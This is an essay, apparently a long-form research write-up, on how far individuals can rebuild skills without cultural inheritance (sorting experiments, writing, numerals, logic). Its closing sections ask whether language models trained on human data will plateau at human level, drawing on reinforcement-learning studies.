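Choosing teachers by score can make up for poor transmission, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that two of the 15 people in a generation use gnome sort, and that anyone who copies them has a 35% chance of learning it. If 15 learners each copy one person at random, an average of two will copy a gnome sorter, and 0.7 will learn the method. If each learner instead sees the scores of eight random candidates and copies the best, the eight will include a gnome sorter 80% of the time, so an average of 15 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 4.2 people will learn it. The next generation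 then has about four gnome sorters to learn from instead of fewer than one. The real populations did better than this estimate, probably because people could learn from three teachers and because some rediscovered the method on their own.

The methods that last are the easiest to copy, unless learners can tell who is doing well, in which case a harder method can survive if it gives better results. In a further experiment, people learned the complex algorithms mainly by watching demonstrations, although written descriptions helped somewhat. This counts slightly against theories that give language and reason-giving the main role in cumulative culture, but a sorting method is unusually easy to show. Teaching long division or a legal argument probably takes more explanation.

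### A strategy that one person in 600 found

Because so many people could find gnome sort alone, the sorting experiment doesn't show what happens when a discovery is rare. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) used a harder problem. Participants made ten moves through a network of nodes joined by links, and each link won or lost them points. A cautious player could earn 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A player who accepted three early losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 and earn as much as 7 × 400 − 150 = 2,650.

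People strongly avoided the losses. In 15 all-human populations, one participant out of 600 discovered the better strategy, and four others later learned it. In another 15 populations, three of the eight members of the first generation were computer programs that had found the strategy by trial and error on 1,000 networks. Later participants chose whom to learn from by average score, without knowing which candidates were programs. People learned the strategy in all 15 of these populations. In nine of them, at least one person in every later generation used it, even though the programs were present only in the first.

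The comparison with the programs is uneven because people in the first generation had practised on only six networks. The researchers had also adjusted the problem until it had a strategy that was hard to find but easy to copy. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn ones that needed a long, exact series of moves. The result of nine out of 15 is therefore weak evidence of how often people would keep a rare discovery outside the laboratory. But it shows that people can learn, use and pass on a method that almost none of them would have found in the time they had. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation also understood the strategy well enough to describe it in writing.

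A better method doesn't always last, even when people can see it working. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an earlier experiment with a similar problem, in which a program's solutions improved people's results only temporarily. People also seemed to copy the program less often than they copied other people who had done equally well.

### Methods that need two people

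Someone who has learned gnome sort can use it regardless of what others do. Other methods, such as taking turns, work only if both people follow them. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026) studied such methods with a game in which two players chose spaces in a virtual car park at the same time. The players paid a high price if they picked the same space and got a discount if they picked different spaces of the same colour.

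Earlier pairs had worked out their own procedures by chatting. In one procedure, a player took the cheapest space in any colour that appeared at least twice, the partner took the second cheapest, and they swapped roles every round. The researchers taught three such procedures to new players, who had to predict the original pair's choices correctly before they could start. They then formed 674 pairs, some of players who had learned the same procedure and some of players who had learned different ones. Halfway through the game, some pairs could chat.

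When partners had learned different procedures and couldn't chat, only 11% used either one successfully. With a chat of up to five minutes, 52% did. For partners who had learned the same procedure, the figures were 24% and 59%. Without chat, even these partners had to work out who would take which role, which helps explain the low figure of 24%.

Some pairs who couldn't talk found a simpler procedure, in which one player always took the better space. This was easier to coordinate but less fair. The turn-taking procedure was especially likely to disappear. Everyone in this experiment had shown that they understood the procedure they had learned, so difficulty in learning can't be the only reason complex methods die out. They can also fail because other people expect something different. The benefit of a short conversation fits Tomasello's emphasis on shared goals better than the sorting results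 do.

### Children and the hidden rabbits

Adults bring years of schooling to a sorting problem. Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025), in *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, gave 123 children aged four to nine a version in which they had to line up six cartoon rabbits from shortest to tallest. A wall hid everything but the rabbits' shoes. When a child picked a pair, the two rabbits swapped places only if they were in the wrong order. Nobody taught the children a method. They decided when to stop, and then found out whether the order was right and how many comparisons they had made.

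Piaget asked children to arrange sticks by length and concluded that they rely on unsystematic trial and error until about age seven. Yang and her colleagues argue that he underestimated them. They report that all 123 children could sort the rabbits when the heights were visible, but a child had to succeed at this to continue, and the analysis left out children who didn't finish the experiment.

When the heights were hidden, children got the order right on 38.7% of trials, compared with 64.5% for the adults who had worked alone in the earlier study. Simulations that chose comparisons at random, using the same number as each child had made, succeeded 19.9% of the time. That rate is high because a comparison can never make the order worse, so enough random comparisons will eventually sort the row. The children succeeded almost twice as often, so their choices were clearly better than random.

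Yang and colleagues also found signs of known algorithms in 230 of 667 trials (34.5%). Selection sort appeared in 110 trials and shaker sort in 141, and 21 of these trials showed both. In shaker sort, a person compares neighbours all the way along the row, then all the way back, and repeats this until the row is in order.

The test for these algorithms was generous, because a trial counted if it contained five matching comparisons in a row, whatever the child did before or after. For selection sort, this meant comparing the rabbit at one end with each of the other five, which is only the first third of the method. For shaker sort, a single sweep along the row was enough. One sweep from left to right guarantees only that the tallest rabbit reaches the right-hand end, and it would sort just 32 of the 720 possible starting orders.

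Yang and her colleagues reply that children often carry out a method imperfectly, and that nobody could produce these patterns without a working understanding of the method. Chance is a poor explanation, since random choices would produce the selection-sort pattern in 0.003% of trials and the shaker-sort pattern in 0.13%. But a child might click along a row of rabbits just to be sure of visiting them all. The selection-sort pattern is better evidence, because the child has to keep returning to the same place. Children were also much more likely to get the order right on trials that contained either pattern, though we would expect some of this if older children were better at everything.

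The patterns became more common with age, rising from 3% of trials at four to 54% at nine. The four-year-olds produced them in only two of 69 trials, and both seem to have come from the same child, which is too little evidence to say that four-year-olds use sorting algorithms. Five-year-olds produced the patterns in about a quarter of their trials, which is better evidence that some children sort systematically before Piaget expected them to. These results don't show that children can find gnome sort, because the researchers didn't look for it.

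### What the participants already knew

Neither sorting study shows what people can do without culture. The adults could read instructions, use a computer and follow the arbitrary rules of a game, and some may have already known sorting methods. The children took part in a museum, a laboratory or a classroom, and even the five-year-olds had probably lined things up by size, recited the numbers in order and practised going along a row from one end to the other. The researchers also supplied the goal, a way to compare two items and feedback on the results. Outside the studies, a person would first have to notice that sorting was a problem worth solving.

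In a commentary on the 2022 study, quoted in *Humans don't have culture because we're smart* (2022), Joseph Henrich argued that people are smart because they have culture, and not the other way round. The experiment supports part of this. Most people who worked alone never found gnome sort, and whether it became common depended on how learners chose their teachers. But every lineage of gnome sorters began with someone who had worked it out, so the results also fit Pinker's emphasis on individual ingenuity.

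We also can't tell from the two studies how much that ingenuity depended on schooling. The unschooled children in Kunene had trouble when an experimenter asked them to switch rules or reverse a list, and they might find a row of hidden rabbits just as strange. They might also do well, since the game requires no reading or arithmetic and the child can see what each comparison does.

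## How much one person or one community could rebuild

People rebuild a skill when they develop it again without learning it from anyone who has it. The people in the studies so far each lacked some part of the usual cultural inheritance but had the rest. The table compares their cases.

| Who | Missing | Survived | Lost or weak | How quickly people learned it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
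| Unschooled adults given syllogisms | School | Reasoning about familiar matters | Reasoning from a stranger's premises | Partly within minutes, by imagining a distant planet | Strong that answers differ, weaker on why |
| Unschooled children in Kunene | School | Sorting by one rule, copying gestures | Reversing a list, switching rules | Most could not reverse a list after four explanations | Moderate, as schools were not placed at random |
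| Pupils with a year less school | One year of lessons | Nearly everything | 1 to 5 IQ points | About a year | Strong for one year, not for all schooling |
| Adults with a short count list | Larger number words | Estimates, exact small sets | Matching larger sets from memory | Children take a year or more | Moderate, with small samples |
| Child vendors in Kolkata | Fluent school methods | Sums with several steps | Written division | Hints and payment did little | Strong |
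| Nicaraguan homesigners | A conventional language | Paid work, using money | Exact numbers above three, predicting false beliefs | Not tested | Weak, with four people |
| First deaf pupils in Managua | An established sign language | They made a shared language | Clear signs for left and right and for thoughts | Many learned signs for thoughts within about two years | Strong on the language, weak on its effects |
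| Small children with a tool problem | A demonstration | Using a simple tool | Bending a hook | One demonstration | Strong |
| Adults sorting hidden items | A teacher | A workable method, for some | An efficient method, for most | One session, for about a third | Strong, for one artificial task |
| Polar Inuit after an epidemic | Expert makers | Memory of the tools | Kayaks, bows and leisters | Soon after migrants arrived | One case, but hard to explain away |

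The evidence is weakest for the people who had received the least from their culture. It covers only four homesigners, who had no conventional language, compared with thousands of adults in the sorting experiments, who lacked only a method. The numbers differ so much because researchers can easily withhold a demonstration of a method but can't deprive people of language.

How quickly people learn something is a clue to how much of it is new to them. A sentence about a distant planet could only bring out an ability people already had, while children who take a year to master counting are probably learning something new. But a skill that is quick to learn may still be hard to invent, as the hook and the kayak show.

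### Four groups of skills

Nearly everyone learns to estimate quantities, recognise exactly how many objects there are (up to three), apply a general statement to a particular case and use a simple tool within reach. Most of these abilities appear in children before any lessons, and in unschooled adults in several parts of the world. Nearly everyone probably also learns to pair objects one to one, although tests in two Pirahã villages gave different results. It is less clear whether the same is true of understanding false beliefs. Toddlers look towards the place where a mistaken person will search, but some adult signers who know few signs for thoughts fail explicit tests.

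Adults can make a hook without help, and some individuals can invent a trick for splitting a hard multiplication into easy ones. About one in eight adults found an efficient way to sort six items, and one in 600 found a strategy that began with losses. All these people had other tools to build on. Someone who had never played a game with arbitrary rules would probably do worse, and someone given a month would do better.

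A community can make a language in a generation or two. Deaf pupils in Managua did so within about 15 years, while homesigners on their own did not. A community may also be able to make a short count list. Chrisomalis (2003), in *The Comparative History of Numerical Notation*, holds that every language has number words of some sort, though the Pirahã may be an exception. But nobody has watched a community make its first count list, and the homesigners never made one.

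Kayaks, writing, place-value numerals and formal logic seem to have taken many people, each building on earlier work. The evidence for kayaks is that the Polar Inuit failed to rebuild them for 40 years. Knowledge of how to live off an unfamiliar forest may also have to be built up this way. In 1854, 27 American frontiersmen tried to cross the Isthmus of Darien in Panama after ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) recounts that when their fishhook broke, they could not make a working replacement, or the spears and canoes that the Cuna used. They repeatedly poisoned themselves, and six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest. Their failure is weaker evidence, though, because they had far less time than the Polar Inuit.

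Some ideas appeared late and in few societies, which is evidence that they are hard to rebuild. A lack of need may explain some of these cases, but it explains probability poorly. People had gambled for thousands of years, yet Henrich notes that the modern concept of probability may date only from the late seventeenth century.

Whether one person or one community could rebuild a skill can depend on what they already know. Henrich and Muthukrishna note that more than one person arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection at about the same time. They take this as evidence that the ideas circulating in a community matter more than individual genius. It also suggests that several individuals can each take the last step of a long chain once other people have supplied the earlier ones.

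### How often people have invented writing

Historians usually count three to five inventions of writing. *The Evolution of Writing* lists the Near East, China and Mesoamerica. *The invention, development, and decipherment of writing*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that the scholar Silvia Ferrara counts Egypt separately and adds Easter Island as a possible fifth.

Writing in Mesopotamia, the best-documented case, developed in small steps. People first kept accounts with clay tokens, using one token for each item. They later replaced the tokens with pictures, then invented signs for abstract numbers and for syllables. Alphabetic letters, which stand for single sounds, came only in the second millennium BC. An archaeologist who commented on the Language Log post dates the tokens to as far back as 8,000 years ago, which would be nearly 3,000 years before writing. Chrisomalis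 has reservations about parts of the token theory, but agrees that writing often grew out of numerals or appeared alongside them.

Scholars disagree about whether Egypt invented writing independently. In New Learning Online's *Diamond on the Origins of Writing*, Jared Diamond finds it suspicious that hieroglyphs appeared suddenly and almost fully formed around 3000 BC, only 800 miles from Sumer, which traded with Egypt. The Egyptians represented sounds completely differently from the Sumerians, so they may have borrowed the idea of writing but none of the signs. Diamond thinks China is a much better case for independent invention, because it was 4,000 miles from Sumer and nobody has found early writing between the Indus Valley and China.

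People invented writing independently at least twice, and perhaps five times. The case for independent invention is much stronger in Mesoamerica than in China, because an ocean separated Mesoamerica from the earlier scripts. Until about the 1970s, many scholars thought that writing had spread from Mesopotamia to Egypt and then to China. The sinologist Victor Mair, in a comment on the Language Log post, says that anyone who claims the major scripts arose independently must supply proof. Others reply that we should assume no connection without evidence of one. Neither rule settles the Chinese case. Wheat from western Asia had reached China by the time writing appeared there, so the idea of writing could have travelled too, but no one has shown that it did.

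Borrowing only the idea of an invention still saves a great deal of work. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, had seen that marks on paper could represent speech. By 1821, after about a dozen years of work, he had devised a script of more than 80 signs for the syllables of Cherokee. One person can evidently rebuild most of a writing system if they know that writing is possible.

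The Easter Island script, rongorongo, survives on 27 wooden objects, and nobody can read it. Europeans reached the island in the 1720s, so they can't have inspired the script if it is older than that. Ferrara, Tassoni and colleagues (2024), in *The invention of writing on Rapa Nui (Easter Island)*, dated the wood of four tablets. Three gave dates that fit the eighteenth or nineteenth century, but the wood of the fourth came from a tree that died around 1500.

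That date is when the tree died, not when someone carved the tablet. Ferrara and her colleagues identify the wood as a kind that did not grow on the island, and think it very likely came from a European ship. If so, the islanders carved it after European contact, however old the wood was. It could also have been driftwood, and the islanders often reused old timber. The signs resemble local rock carvings more than any known script, which is better evidence of local invention than the date is. But rongorongo may not have been writing. *Population structure drives cultural diversity in finite populations* favours the view that the signs were memory aids for chants, and that one tablet could serve for several chants.

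### Numerals and formal logic

Numerals are a better-documented case. Chrisomalis compared more than 100 systems from the past 5,000 years and concluded that people had almost certainly invented seven of them independently. These were the earliest systems of Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and the Maya region, the Indus Valley and Inka systems, and one used by the Bambara of West Africa. He could not rule out independent invention for the Etruscan numerals or the Brahmi numerals of India, the ancestors of our digits.

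The early numeral systems served different purposes, which makes borrowing less likely. The Egyptians and Inka kept accounts, the Maya recorded dates, and the earliest known Chinese numerals are on bones used for divination. But none of the inventors started from nothing, since Chrisomalis notes that spoken number words and simple tallies came before written numerals everywhere.

Place value means that a sign's position determines its value, so the 2 in 21 stands for twenty. A 2014 SIAM News review of a later book by Chrisomalis describes two main versions. The Babylonians repeated simple marks within each place, while we use a single digit. According to Chrisomalis, people independently developed the repeated-mark version more than once, but the single-digit version is the only one of his five basic types that did not arise repeatedly.

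Place value usually came late. The Babylonians adopted it about a thousand years after Mesopotamia's first numerals, when scribes began to do more mathematics. Chrisomalis found no case before 1800 in which a system without place value had grown out of one that had it. Although place value therefore seems hard to develop and easy to keep, he warns against treating it as simple progress. Most societies calculated with fingers, counters or an abacus and used written numerals only to record the result, so they had little reason to want place value. A society's lack of it is therefore weak evidence that its people couldn't have invented it.

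Some claims that one culture borrowed from another have little evidence behind them. One scholar insisted that the Maya concept of zero had come from Babylon because the two cultures' zeros were somewhat similar. In the early twentieth century, several others proposed that our digits came from Greece, a claim that had no basis except Eurocentrism, according to SIAM News. We do know that borrowing took place in the Arctic, where Inupiaq students designed new numerals based on twenty, to match the number words of their own language. The students invented the signs, but they had grown up with our digits and already knew the principle of place value from them.

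How many times people invented formal logic depends on what we mean by "formal". In the fourth century BC, Aristotle sorted valid arguments from invalid ones by their form alone. He used letters for the terms, so that "all A are B, and all B are C, so all A are C" covers any subject. Scholars of the Nyāya school in India taught an argument in five parts: there is fire on the hill; because there is smoke; where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen; this hill has smoke; so there is fire on it. The followers of Mozi in China compared sentences with the same form and found that the form could mislead, since robbers are people but, they said, killing robbers is not killing people.

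People may have invented formal logic only once if it requires letters that stand for terms and a list of valid forms, or about three times if it means any general study of what makes an argument good. The Indian scholar Satis Chandra Vidyabhusana argued in the early twentieth century that Indian logicians had drawn on Aristotle. One reason to doubt this is that the standard Indian argument includes a familiar example, such as a kitchen to show that smoke comes with fire, and Aristotle's syllogism has no place for one. Under either definition, formal logic appeared well over 2,000 years after writing, although the ability to draw simple conclusions from general statements is far more widespread.

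### Five steps, alone and in a group

The sorting experiment gives a rough way to calculate the value of a group. Thompson and colleagues found that 13% of people working alone discovered the more efficient of the two main methods. Suppose that a skill needs five steps, and that a person has a 13% chance of finding each. The chance that one person finds all five is

0.13 × 0.13 × 0.13 × 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 27,000.

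Now suppose 15 people work on one step each generation and keep whatever anyone finds. All 15 fail with probability 0.87¹⁵, or 12%, so the group has an 88% chance of finding the step. Each step takes 1 / 0.88 = 1.14 generations on average, so five steps take about six generations.

Part of the group's advantage comes from its size, since six generations include about 90 people. But most of it comes from sharing. If 90 people each worked alone and shared nothing, there would be only a 0.3% chance that any of them found all five steps.

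The calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard, that finding one doesn't make a person more likely to find another, and that people recognize a useful step when they see it. It also assumes that each person makes one attempt and that the group never loses anything. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | One person finds all five steps | Average time for a group of 15 |
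|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 27,000 | 6 generations |
| The same 13% of people can find every step | 1 in 8 | 1 generation |
| Each step is half as likely as the one before | 1 in 28 million | 19 generations |
| Each find has a 35% chance of reaching the next generation | 1 in 27,000 | 16 generations |
| One person in 600 can find each step | 1 in 78 trillion | 200 generations |
| No step is useful until all five are in place | 1 in 27,000 | 1,800 generations |

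How well one person does depends most on whether the steps are independent. If the same people tend to find every step, a talented individual can do nearly as well as a group. Real cases probably lie between this and full independence. Persistence also helps. Someone with a fresh 13% chance each week of finding the next step would need about 38 weeks on average to find all five, though people who fail once often fail again for the same reason.

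Making the early steps useless sets the group back more than any other change, because the group then has no reason to keep them and must wait for one person to find all five. At 25 years per generation, that would take about 45,000 years. Writing didn't have this problem, because clay tokens were useful for keeping accounts long before anyone wrote a sentence.

The 35% figure is the success rate of people who learned from a high performer in the sorting experiment, and it would apply if each inventor had a single apprentice. Having more teachers helps. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe an experiment in which people passed on climbing knots and a photo-editing task, with either more or fewer teachers from the previous generation. By the end, the worst performer in the group with more teachers was better than the best performer in the group with fewer.

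A community's size matters most for rare discoveries. If one person in 600 can find each step, a community of 600 that shares everything would need about eight generations. Forty separate bands of 15 would have just as many inventors in total, but each band would need about 200 generations because the bands don't share discoveries.

All these versions also assume that a group keeps adding steps. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2026) identify this assumption as a bias in earlier models. In their simulation, one string of ones and zeros represents a society's know-how and another represents its problems. The closer the match, the more resources the society has for further changes, which can lengthen or shorten either string or change its digits. Most simulated societies ran out of resources, and open-ended growth was extremely rare. How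 rare depends on the settings, such as how quickly the resources needed rise with complexity, so we can't infer from the simulation how often real societies stall. But its results are a good reason to treat six generations as a best case.

### What only human brains can learn

Nativists, who think that much of the mind is innate, have a strong reply, which is that every person in the first table had a human brain, so comparing them can't reveal what that brain contributes. Other animals can live among people for years without learning to write or do long division. A chimpanzee called Ai learned to label sets with digits, but only after long training and one digit at a time, whereas children grasp how the later number words work once they have learned "three" or "four". On this view, culture supplies tools that only human brains can acquire.

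The historical record gives nativists some support, because separate inventors repeatedly came up with similar numeral systems. SIAM News reports that every system in Chrisomalis's survey has a base that is a multiple of ten, which he traces partly to our fingers. Several systems also have a special sign for five, so nobody has to write the same sign more than four times in a row. Four is close to the number of objects people can see exactly without counting.

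Henrich, who gives culture more credit than most, accepts much of the reply. He agrees that innate structure matters, that other species have not shown human levels of abstract thought, and that children learn from others far better than apes do. He disagrees about where these abilities came from, and thinks that a simple form of culture came first and then favoured brains that were better at learning it. He also mentions a proposal that greater capacity for abstraction became an advantage because learning from other people gives children much more experience to generalize from. This remains a hypothesis, and a capacity that evolved for this reason would still be innate.

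A human brain is necessary for logic and arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that the brain contains either in advance. The general talent for learning that Heyes proposes would also explain the difference between children and chimpanzees. A human brain isn't sufficient either, since people had one long before anyone wrote a number.

No study yields a single percentage for how much of human reasoning is innate. The people studied have human brains but lack part of human culture, while apes raised by humans have much of the culture but different brains. The reasoning lost in each case can't be counted as a share of one total, just as a wall can't be divided between Lewontin's two workers when one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

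## Whether training on human data caps a model at human level

A child may need only a few years to learn a skill that took many generations to develop. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they can acquire many such skills at once. Some researchers therefore expect a human-level plateau, in which AI progress slows once systems have absorbed what people already know.

### The plateau argument

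Some writers describe the written record as a "culture overhang", a stock of knowledge that people took thousands of years to build and that a model can absorb very quickly. The argument runs as follows:

1. People's ability in advanced subjects depends heavily on cultural inheritance, much of which is in writing.
2. A model can absorb written knowledge far faster than people produced it.
3. Once it has done so, it can improve further only by making discoveries.
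4. Making discoveries is much slower than learning what others have discovered.
5. Models are not much better than people at making discoveries.
6. AI progress will therefore slow sharply at about human level.

The evidence on kayaks, numerals and sorting methods supports the claims that advanced skills depend on cultural inheritance and that discovery is slow. But all of it comes from people and other animals, so it doesn't support the fifth premise.

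The meaning of "human level" is also unclear. A model that contained all the knowledge people have written down, and nothing more, would still contain far more than any one person knows.

A model's progress could slow sharply at human level and still continue. Suppose a model takes three months to absorb 5,000 years of written knowledge, a rate of 20,000 years of progress per year. If it then makes discoveries ten times as fast as people do, its progress will have slowed 2,000-fold. That would look flat on a graph, but the model would still make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade.

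If people learn much of their reasoning from culture, models can get much of their ability from the written record, though that source may then run out. It would also mean that people didn't reach their present level through some rare quality of the brain that a machine would have to copy. If they got there mostly by trying things, keeping what worked and passing it on, a system that did the same things faster could go further.

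### The case for a limit

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues describe language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which help people use what others have learned. In one of their experiments, from 2023, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which people often use with a compass, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. On problems of this kind, the models chose the useful object less often than children did. Those models are now badly out of date, so the result shows little about current ones. The library comparison also fits less well when developers train a model by letting it attempt problems and reinforcing what works.

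Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a different case for a limit in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody had given them any new data. People built modern mathematics without software to check their proofs. AI systems can also improve at mathematics through practice, but they can rely on programs such as Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof. No such program exists for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business.

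Byrnes divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. He thought the models of early 2025 could select good ideas to some extent but had no good way to build on them. A person who notices that a belief is mistaken can drop it for good, and new textbooks leave out ideas that turned out to be wrong. A model could correct itself within a conversation, but its permanent knowledge changed only when developers trained it again.

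One objection is that people haven't made much progress without outside checks either. Byrnes imagines a cynic who says that moral philosophy, economics and similar fields have made no appreciable progress in 50 years. Byrnes thinks this goes too far but has "a kernel of truth". If so, people depend more on experiments and other outside tests than the example of the mathematicians suggests, and models are at less of a disadvantage. Models' lack of lasting memory also seems a poor reason to expect a permanent limit, since developers can train each new model on what earlier ones found.

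In *Foom & Doom 1*, also from 2025, Byrnes predicts that language models will never become superintelligent but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain does, eventually will. His main evidence is that humans invented farming, science and rockets, all with the same brain design. That is good evidence that such a learning method exists, but it doesn't show that language models can't reach the same results in another way.

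He also compares the search for this method to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote. He points out that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, so a fairly simple way of learning could also have escaped researchers for decades. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Byrnes said that language models struggle more the further they get into territory that no human has explored. Shapira doubted that this limits them much in practice, saying they can already write almost any program. Byrnes also said he no longer uses the word "plateau", because a system can keep improving at some things, as chess engines do at chess, and still never match people at others.

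### Predicting more than the writer knew

A model trained to predict human text may have to learn things that the writers did not know or did not need to work out. Suppose a textbook contains the line "8,051 = 83 × 97". The author could have produced it by multiplying 83 by 97. A model that predicts the line from left to right is given 8,051 first and has to find its factors, which is much harder.

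*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an example from astronomy. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later used the records to show that the planets move in ellipses. A model trained to predict Brahe's next entry for Mars would do better if it could work out when the planet would appear to stop and move backwards across the sky. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the model helped it do this, even though Brahe didn't know the laws of planetary motion.

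The example shows that a model could learn more from a text than its writer understood, but not that it will. A model could improve its predictions a good deal with only a rough rule, such as that Mars turns back about every 26 months. The same page cites studies in which models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Predicting most writing also takes much less insight than predicting a table of planetary positions, so training on it does less to develop that insight.

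### Combining experts and cancelling their errors

A person can read only a tiny fraction of what people have written, while a model can train on much of it. With 100 specialist fields, there are 4,950 possible pairs. A person who has mastered two fields can combine ideas from only one of those pairs, but a model that had learned all 100 fields could in principle combine ideas from any pair.

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson made a medical discovery of this kind without doing an experiment. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, often have unusually viscous blood. Researchers had barely connected the two sets of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. Byrnes says the data he needs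 for his own neuroscience research also often exists already, in papers that nobody has analysed well.

But a system can contain both parts of an idea without combining them, like the children who understood hooks and could bend a pipe cleaner but didn't think to bend one into a hook.

Combining many people's answers can also remove errors. Suppose that 11 people judge whether a statement is true, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right if at least six of them are right. There are 462 ways to choose which six, so the chance that exactly six are right is

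462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.22.

If eleven people answer a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such people, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that has learned how people tend to answer a question, and gives the most common answer, works much like this vote.

The gain disappears if people all make the same errors. If all 11 always repeat what they read in the same unreliable textbook, the majority is right 60% of the time, like each of its members. If they repeat the textbook on half the questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy on a subject that most people misunderstand. If each person is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 25% of the time.

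People often share errors because they learn from one another. Pooling should therefore work well against slips, such as mistakes in arithmetic, but badly against popular misconceptions. It also can't produce an idea that nobody in the pool has had, unless the idea combines things that different people know.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a person to have found the answer first. In mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Go programs became stronger than any human player partly through reinforcement learning. In 2025 researchers began to argue about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only brings out abilities they already had.

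Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the original models, known as base models, with the same models after reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 821 difficult mathematics problems that were not in its reinforcement training.

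| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A simple example shows how the results in both columns can be correct. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises A to 60% but makes the model stop using the approach that occasionally solved B. The average success rate per attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model will solve only A.

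On a set of 30 competition problems, one trained model solved 19, and its base model solved the same 19 and four others. Yue and his colleagues suggest that this happens because there are far too many possible texts for a model to explore at random. Nearly all its attempts follow habits from its earlier training, and most departures from those habits are nonsense that earns no reward. The researchers found that a model could go beyond its original range if it learned from a stronger model's written solutions, much like the children who made a hook only after a demonstration.

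Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is a serious concern when a model has many attempts. Each answer in the 30-problem competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses at a problem would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another AI model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model they tested beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

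Rewarding correct answers can improve a model's reasoning even when nobody checks that reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30% of the time. Of every 100 solutions, 18 reach the right answer through sound reasoning and 24 reach it through unsound reasoning. Sound reasoning therefore makes up 18 of the 42 rewarded solutions, or 43%, compared with 20% of all solutions. Training on the rewarded solutions should make sound reasoning more common.

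Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the original finding. Yue and his colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 they checked, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. In one programming comparison, the trained model solved a problem that its base model had not, but failed four that the base model had solved.

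With the usual training method, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every attempt gets zero and training on that problem doesn't change the model.

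Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this by having a teacher write out solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond a model's limit. The model learned from these and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning, in three rounds. Across five small models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. This suggests that a little teaching can make more problems usable for a model's practice. It is weaker evidence about what a model could discover alone, because the teacher supplied the first solutions.

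*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar pattern with chained algebra problems, where each answer fed into the next. Models trained on chains of two problems before reinforcement learning got better at chains of three to five. Models that could solve the separate problems but had never been trained on a chain did not improve. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so this question isn't settled either.

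Yue and colleagues make a good case that the training they tested mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But their models were small compared with those of the leading laboratories, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. The limit they describe is also based on what the base model can do in a few hundred attempts, not on what people can do. Suppose a base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance, on each attempt, of writing a proof that no person has found. In 10,000 attempts it has a 63% chance of producing the proof, and if a computer can check proofs, developers can find the correct one and train on it. Reinforcement learning could therefore take a model past human level even if it only made existing abilities more reliable.

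### What human evolution implies for AI

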